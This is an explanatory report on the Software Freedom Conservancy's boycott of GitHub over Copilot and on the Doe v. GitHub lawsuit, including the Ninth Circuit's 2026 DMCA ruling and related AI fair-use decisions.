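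Some smaller projects do credit SFC. The developer who writes the blog Artful Robot put the campaign's notice on most of his 120 repositories, moved the projects to Codeberg and referred readers to SFC for the reasons. The notice, which states that he does not consent to Copilot's use of his code, is a protest and does not legally prevent that use if it is fair use. Kordex's *Moving to Codeberg* mentions the boycott in its history of the dispute, alongside Copilot's copying of a famous function from the game Quake. Kordex had already banned AI-generated contributions in 2023, so SFC was one influence among several.

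Better-known projects gave other reasons for leaving GitHub. The programming language Zig left in November 2025, and Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) mostly criticizes GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automatic tests. Actions had become so unreliable that some changes to Zig's main branch went untested. Zig also hoped that fewer people would break its ban on AI contributions once they no longer saw GitHub's prompts to use Copilot, but called this a bonus. The statement does not mention SFC. In the forum thread *Haskell on Codeberg*, the user who set up a new home for Haskell projects called GitHub "increasingly unstable", and the maintainers of the installer GHCup moved there. Graser (2026), in *MovingPandas is moving to Codeberg*, cited GitHub's declining performance and a good year of testing Codeberg.

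The complaint from Gentoo, a version of Linux, was closer to SFC's. PC Gamer's *After Microsoft couldn't keep its AI hands to itself* quotes Gentoo as saying it was leaving GitHub "mostly because of the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories". heise online's *Too much Copilot* adds that Gentoo hosts its main repositories itself and that the move was gradual. But Gentoo objected to Microsoft pushing Copilot on its developers, while SFC had first objected, in 2022, to Microsoft training Copilot on copylefted code. SFC has since added the newer complaint to its campaign page, which says that users cannot stop Copilot from generating bug reports and proposed changes.

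Most of these projects went to Codeberg, which SFC had suggested on the day the boycott began. SFC may have helped make Codeberg familiar, but Zig, Haskell and MovingPandas moved because GitHub was working badly.

### The critics

Developers who leave GitHub can't bring its community with them. Maganti (2026) argued in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* that many sites can host a repository, but only GitHub has a very large community whose members already have accounts, know how the site works and find new projects there. Codeberg's rule on AI-generated code has since made that site unsuitable for some developers who might have left GitHub.

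SFC mostly accepts this. On its campaign page, it says that developers will find GitHub harder to give up than Facebook. In their FOSDEM talk, *The growing body of proprietary infrastructure for FOSS development*, Karen Sandler, SFC's executive director, and Gingerich (2025) pointed out that FOSS developers had built GitHub's network by taking their projects there, and could build another. Sandler said that most newcomers now think learning to contribute to open source means learning GitHub. An audience member said that hosting a new project elsewhere felt almost antisocial, because it made contributing harder for everyone else. He asked whether independent sites could exchange proposed changes the way servers on the social network Mastodon exchange posts. The developers of Forgejo, the free software that runs Codeberg, are working on this. It would answer the objection better than a notice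 in a README file, but it was still unfinished four years into the boycott.

Other critics thought SFC had chosen the wrong reason for leaving GitHub. Meshed Insights' *AI Code Is Like Public Domain Code* supported leaving because GitHub centralised a tool designed to be distributed, but argued that Copilot was unlikely to infringe copyright and so could not be breaching the GPL. It added that free software gives everyone the right to study code, including by machine. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* also found infringement extremely unlikely, because Copilot copied too little and most of what it copied was basic. The right to study code justifies training on it, but not output that reproduces distinctive GPL code.

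A reader on the news site LWN accused the campaign of a copyright maximalism he had not expected from the free software movement. Wol (2022), in *Why is Copilot so bad?*, replied that the model was fine and the problem was how people might use its output, which had to be a derivative work because it derived from the inputs. That follows the dictionary meaning of "derivative", but copyright law requires more. Kühn's essay had already given SFC's answer to the charge of maximalism, which was that copyleft activists could not risk being the first to give up copyright as a tool. SFC responded to the claim that Copilot was lawful by saying that only a court could decide.

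Meshed Insights still told open source developers not to use Copilot's code. The rules on AI-generated work differ between countries, so a contributor could not assure a project that the code was safe to accept. Kühn had given the same advice despite taking the opposite view of the law.

### From copyleft to an ideal system

SFC had promised in the essay to form a committee that would publish recommendations "as quickly as reasonably possible". SFC's *New Committee Will Investigate Copyleft Implications of AI-Assisted Programming* (2022) named ten members, including Kühn and Sandler, and promised monthly meetings with public minutes. The committee would start by asking whether training on copylefted code defeated the purpose of copyleft, whether output that closely resembled a copylefted program should count as a violation, whether the licences needed to change, and what activists could do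 in the meantime.

In his 2023 message to the Debian list, Kühn urged "extreme caution" about writing new licence terms. He had helped to draft the AGPL and had watched the drafting of GPL version 3, whose long patent section responded to the worries of the time. He thought that section gained users almost nothing and gave corporate lawyers an excuse to reject the whole licence. He wanted activists to enforce their existing licences and explain the dangers of machine learning to the public before writing new terms.

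The committee published its statement in October 2024, after 32 months. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) says the committee had moved on from copyleft because the public could not reproduce any available system and all of them seemed to disrespect users' rights in some way. The committee therefore described an ideal system, summed up as "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout". The software, the model and all the training data would be public and under FOSS licences. The system would help users add the right licence notices and warn them when it had repeated part of its training data.

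Programmers would use this system only to write FOSS. That condition is hard to reconcile with the rest, because a free licence lets people run a program for any purpose. SFC could hope that nobody would use the system for proprietary work, but forbidding it in the licence would make the system nonfree. The statement did not answer the four questions from 2022, and it gave programmers no advice on choosing among existing tools.

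### The 2026 recommendations

SFC published that advice in mid-2026, after member projects began asking for it regularly. *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* lists fourteen points in order of importance. In the first, SFC asks the community to support people who refuse to use AI, and in the second it condemns employers who require it. SFC also says that projects may ban AI-generated contributions but should turn contributors away politely.

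SFC permits AI users to work with even proprietary systems, including a version of Copilot, where these can "massively accelerate FOSS improvements". It calls this a strategic compromise. In 2022, Kühn told users who wanted to avoid infringement not to use Copilot at all. SFC now advises against "jumping to conclusions" about whether AI strips code of its copyleft, and says the legal questions remain open.

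SFC says contributors who act on this permission should review AI-generated code until they understand it in depth. They should also disclose, in machine-readable form, which system and version they used and how it helped, and keep their prompts and notes as part of the source code. SFC advises against sending projects code that no person has checked, unless a project has set aside a place for it. It also warns developers not to let their own skills decline.

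SFC recommends releasing AI-assisted code under a copyleft licence as the safest choice while the courts decide. If code turns out to come from a GPL program, it may then already be under suitable terms. However, the licence does not restore the original author's missing name, and some copyleft licences are incompatible with one another. If a court decides that nobody holds copyright in AI-generated code, a copyleft licence on purely generated code will be unenforceable.

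Many replies to the Software Freedom Conservancy's announcement on Mastodon were hostile. Some readers wanted a total ban and saw any advice on using AI well as support for the companies that sell it. Others argued that a project's freedom to choose its members includes the freedom to shun AI users. Kühn answered that projects following the recommendations could still refuse AI users and needed only to be kind. He compared shunning them to how free software activists had once treated users of Apple and Microsoft products, which he thought had driven people away. Several readers rejected the comparison because using a MacBook mainly affects its owner, while AI-generated code goes into a program others share. Kühn also defended the compromise on proprietary tools by noting that Stallman could not have created GNU's compiler and text editor if he had boycotted everything proprietary.

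The comparison with Stallman's tools does not answer the objection that an AI system, unlike a proprietary editor, may put other people's code into the program someone writes with it. One reader asked how SFC could call such systems an appropriate compromise while saying that nobody yet knew whether their output was safe to license. Another asked how a project would know that a contributor had used AI. Kühn agreed that detection was an unsolved problem, so the disclosure rule depends on contributors' honesty. When a third reader complained that the passage on legal questions was evasive, Kühn apologised for the wording and said that he had a year of notes on the subject and that SFC would publish more in stages.

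## What the Doe v. GitHub lawsuit tested

When people told SFC that Copilot was lawful, it replied that only a court could decide. Four months into the boycott, two programmers sued GitHub. Their lawyers did not claim copyright infringement, the claim that would have made GitHub defend Friedman's statement about fair use before a judge. After four years, no judge in the case has ruled on whether GitHub could legally train Copilot on other people's code.

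### The complaint

In Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed on 3 November, J. Doe 1 of California and J. Doe 2 of Illinois sued GitHub, Microsoft and a group of OpenAI companies. Between them, the two plaintiffs had published code on GitHub under five licences, including the GPL and the AGPL. J. Does 3 and 4, who brought the second suit a week later, listed only GPL and AGPL code.

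The lawyers wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had kept copyrighted work in a public GitHub repository under any of eleven licences that the site suggests to its users. All eleven, copyleft or not, require attribution, and the lawyers based their main claim on this requirement.

US law calls the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms copyright management information (CMI). Section 1202(b) of the DMCA forbids people to intentionally remove or alter CMI without permission, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it. The ban applies only if they know, or have reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. A typical violation is cropping a photographer's name off a picture before posting it on a website. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Copilot removed CMI from code in the same way, and that programmers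 who never saw a licence would break it without knowing.

The lawyers probably left out infringement to deprive GitHub of fair use, the main argument it had made in public. They wrote in the second complaint, also titled *Class Action Complaint* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2022), that fair use is a defence to infringement only, and "cannot be used to avoid liability" for breach of contract or violations of the DMCA. Omitting infringement also had a practical advantage, because American authors must register a work with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few programmers do. Courts have mostly not required registration for claims under section 1202.

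The lawyers raised copyleft only briefly. In one of their twelve counts, for breach of the open source licences, they accused the companies of failing to supply Copilot's source code. They also defined Copilot, in a footnote, as a derivative work of the code used to train it. This is close to Kühn's argument that the model is a work based on that code.

The lawyers also cited SFC's unanswered request for legal authorities. GitHub's support staff had since told a customer that training on public data "is considered fair use across the machine learning community". The lawyers replied that such training was illegal whatever the community thought, although they had written that no court had considered the question.

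Some of the plaintiffs' evidence of copying was good. Given the opening of a JavaScript function called `isEven`, Codex completed it with a solution from the textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*. It then added three tests and gave the expected answer to the last one as "??". In the book, the question marks are a blank for the reader to fill in, so Codex had almost certainly reproduced the exercise. Given the same prompt, Copilot wrote a single line that checked whether the number was divisible by two. The plaintiffs' lawyers traced that line to an online tutorial, but almost any programmer would write it.

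### Nine billion dollars

The lawyers estimated that damages under section 1202 alone would exceed $9 billion. Microsoft had reported 1.2 million Copilot users in June 2022. The lawyers assumed that each had received one unlawful suggestion, and counted three violations per suggestion, for the missing name, notice and licence terms. That makes 3.6 million violations, and the statutory minimum is $2,500 each:

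1,200,000 × 3 × $2,500 = $9,000,000,000

The arithmetic is correct, but the complaint also includes an estimate a hundred times lower, based on 1% of users receiving one unlawful suggestion. The table shows both estimates, along with the result if a court counted each suggestion as one violation. The statutory maximum is $25,000 per violation.

| Assumption | Violations | At the minimum | At the maximum |
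|---|---|---|---|
| Every user affected once, three violations each | 3,600,000 | $9 billion | $90 billion |
| 1% of users affected once, three violations each | 36,000 | $90 million | $900 million |
| Every user affected once, one violation each | 1,200,000 | $3 billion | $30 billion |

An estimate of one copied snippet per user is plausible. The lawyers quoted newer GitHub research which found that about 1% of suggestions might contain a match with the training data longer than roughly 150 characters. The Rothchilds had relied on a figure of 0.1%. At the newer rate, a programmer who takes fifty suggestions a day would get a match every two working days on average.

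However, a match is not necessarily a violation. The snippet may be too simple for copyright to protect, or its author may have put it in the public domain. The companies must also have had the knowledge that section 1202 requires. The estimate therefore assumed that the plaintiffs would win the legal argument. In the LWN article *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, Corbet (2022) quoted the $9 billion passage and doubted that the suit would lead to good results.

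### SFC's reservations and the FSF's silence

Butterick and the Saveri firm approached the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) before they filed the lawsuit. SFC wrote in *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), published the day after the filing, that it had discussed with them copyleft policy and the risk that such a novel case would lead to "problematic interpretations of copyleft". The lawyers told SFC that their plaintiffs wanted to move very quickly.

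SFC referred the plaintiffs to the Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement, which it had drafted with the FSF. Under the Principles, people who enforce the GPL should aim for compliance and treat a lawsuit as a last resort. SFC singled out the rule that enforcement "must never prioritize financial gain", and asked the plaintiffs, and any who joined them later, to endorse the Principles.

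SFC also warned that a victory might be a loss for FOSS licensing if the remedies did not correct GitHub's behaviour. A company facing a claim for billions has a strong reason to settle. A settlement could pay programmers for past copying but leave Copilot unchanged, giving users no more freedom than before.

Besides money, the plaintiffs asked for an injunction requiring Copilot to supply the missing notices with its output. These would have helped programmers comply with the GPL by showing them which suggestions came from GPL code. In their licence claim, the plaintiffs also asked the court to make the companies follow every term of the licences on the training code. If the court had agreed that Copilot was a derivative work, the companies might have had to release its source. SFC worried that the plaintiffs might give up these demands in exchange for money, and an endorsement of the Principles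 would have made that harder to justify.

SFC said that it was not commenting on the legal claims, but it wrote that there were "many strong claims to pursue", called Copilot an unprecedented licence violation and told GitHub to retract its "incorrect" claim of fair use. These statements are hard to reconcile with SFC's view that only a court could settle the question. SFC seems to have wanted a ruling without trusting this case to produce a good one. It also pointed out that most of its readers would probably belong to the class and would have to decide whether to take part, a decision SFC was also making.

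The plaintiffs do not appear to have endorsed the Principles publicly. The FSF does not appear to have commented on the suit, even though it helped write the Principles and paid for papers on whether GPL authors had a claim.

### The dismissals

The plaintiffs lost most of their case before it reached the appeals court. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar first ruled in May 2023, dismissing most of the claims, including fraud and parts of the DMCA claim. The plaintiffs then amended their complaint.

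In January 2024 Tigar considered whether each plaintiff had standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury of their own. Examples from textbooks could not show such an injury. According to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, he let Does 1, 2 and 5 seek damages because they had given enough reason to think that the tools would reproduce their code, while Does 3 and 4 had no examples of this and could ask only for an injunction. The *Second Amended Complaint*, which followed, has four examples of the plaintiffs' own code, two "essentially verbatim" and two in modified form.

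Tigar also dismissed several claims under state law, including unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because federal copyright law displaces state claims that protect the same rights.

The remaining question was whether section 1202(b) applies only when the copy without CMI is identical to the original. Tigar held that it does, and dismissed the rest of the DMCA claim in June 2024. Appeals normally wait until a case is over, but he allowed an early one on this question. The plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit to hear the appeal (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, *Petition for Permission to Appeal Order Certified Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)*, 2024).

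The programmers argued that neither the wording nor the purpose of section 1202 requires an identical copy. They said that if it did, a copyist could escape liability by deleting the author's name and renaming one variable. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), two digital rights groups, defended the identical-copy rule in their brief. They argued that it keeps the law focused on preventing infringement and discourages people from making a business of threatening lawsuits. They also argued that it protects fair use, because someone who lawfully quotes or adapts part of a work will often leave out the notices and might otherwise owe thousands of dollars for each omission.

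*Doe 1 v. Github*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page tracking the appeal, lists the Authors Guild and publishers' associations among the programmers' supporters. The ruling does not name the FSF or SFC among the friends of the court. Both knew more about open source licences than the publishers did, but SFC had already decided not to comment on the legal claims. A brief for the programmers would also have meant asking for stronger copyright law.

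### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Ninth Circuit ruled on 16 September 2026. Miller, writing for the panel, accepted that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But he held that they had no claim under section 1202(b), because Copilot does not "remove or alter" copyright management information from a copy of an existing work but creates new works that never contained it.

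Cropping a photographer's name off a picture removes CMI, but painting the picture from memory without the name does not. The painting may still infringe the photographer's copyright. Miller in effect treated Copilot like the painter. In the earlier example, the programmer who wrote the thirty-line GPL function could still sue for infringement, but could not use section 1202 merely because Copilot's version lacked her name.

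The parties had argued about how similar a copy must be, but under Miller's reasoning, similarity hardly matters. The programmers lost even though they had alleged that Copilot reproduced some of their code essentially verbatim. The $9 billion estimate depended entirely on the claim they lost.

The difference between removing a copyright notice and never including it can be unclear when developers control what their software leaves out. The 2022 complaint alleged that early versions of Copilot sometimes produced licence text and copyright notices, and that GitHub had altered it to stop. GitHub said Copilot no longer offered the GPL for an empty file because it now needed a file to have some content before making suggestions. That explains only the empty-file example. If GitHub had also filtered notices out of longer suggestions, the plaintiffs would have had a better argument that the notices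 were removed.

The programmers also argued that the companies had removed CMI earlier, while preparing or training on the code. The panel refused to consider this theory. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the judges thought the programmers had not given the court enough notice of it. The 2022 complaint did contain a version of the theory, alleging that the defendants had removed CMI by "incorporating" the code into Copilot without it. Other plaintiffs can still raise the theory, but they will need evidence that CMI was removed. GitHub's count of 700,000 copies of the GPL in the training data suggests that much of the licence text was still there.

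The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed the ruling, which Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called a big win for internet users and programmers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had also filed a brief against the plaintiffs, credited the court with saving AI training in the title of its *Doe v. Github* (2026). That exaggerates the ruling, because the judges rejected a claim about output and declined to discuss training.

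The day after the Ninth Circuit ruled, Anthropic cited the decision in asking a judge to reject a similar DMCA claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors in *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports its bid* (2026).

### What is left of the case

Two claims for breach of contract remain. The original complaints also had two, one for breaking the open source licences and one for breaking GitHub's own terms and privacy statement. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a rehearing of the appeal or a new ruling by Tigar.

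A claim for breach of the licences is close to SFC's theory in the Vizio case, and it depends on whether the companies accepted the licences. The programmers' lawyers argued in 2022 that the companies accepted them by using the code. GitHub can answer that it used the code under its terms of service, or that fair use meant it needed no licence. So fair use could return to the case, despite the lawyers' efforts to keep it out.

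The contract claims could also lead a court to decide whether the model is a work based on the training code. The AGPL is a more promising basis for that argument than the GPL, because GitHub offered Copilot as a service and did not distribute the model. Miller did not address any of this, and his phrase "new works" refers only to Copilot's output.

### Training and fair use in other courts

Judges in other cases have ruled on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, but the main decisions concern books and legal writing. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that such training could be fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that one of them, William Alsup, approved the training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* but not the building of a library of pirated books. The ruling on pirated books has little bearing on GitHub, which already hosted the code it used.

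In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. The Rothchilds had expected courts to reason this way about purpose. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the finding meant that the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it. Most copyleft authors would struggle to prove such harm. It would be easier for companies that release a program under the GPL and also sell licences to customers who want to avoid its conditions.

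The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled the other way on 29 September 2026, holding that a start-up called Ross had not made fair use of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the research service Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had built a search engine for court decisions, and its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many with questions taken from the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Some law firms had switched to Ross.

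Ross's system only returned passages from existing court decisions, whereas Copilot writes code. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court specified that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, says the court's fair use analysis should concern AI companies.

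The reasoning could help programmers who can show that Copilot competes with their software. A programmer who gets a function from Copilot may no longer need the free library that contains it. The lawyers in *Doe v. GitHub* had alleged that Copilot was meant to "replace a huge swath of open source", and pointed to a talk called "How to compete with open source—and win" at GitHub's conference. But they had not claimed infringement, so they could not use these facts to argue against fair use.

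The Third Circuit also held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that nobody can own a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea. Merger is especially important for code. It is a good reason to deny copyright in the one-line `isEven` function, but a much weaker reason to deny it in thirty distinctive lines.

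The Third Circuit's decision does not bind courts in California, where the GitHub case is. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the question as unsettled on 5 November. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) calls the combined lawsuits against OpenAI the most important chance so far to resolve it. A ruling in those cases would help show whether training on GPL code needs permission, but it would not decide what the GPL requires of a company that needs it.
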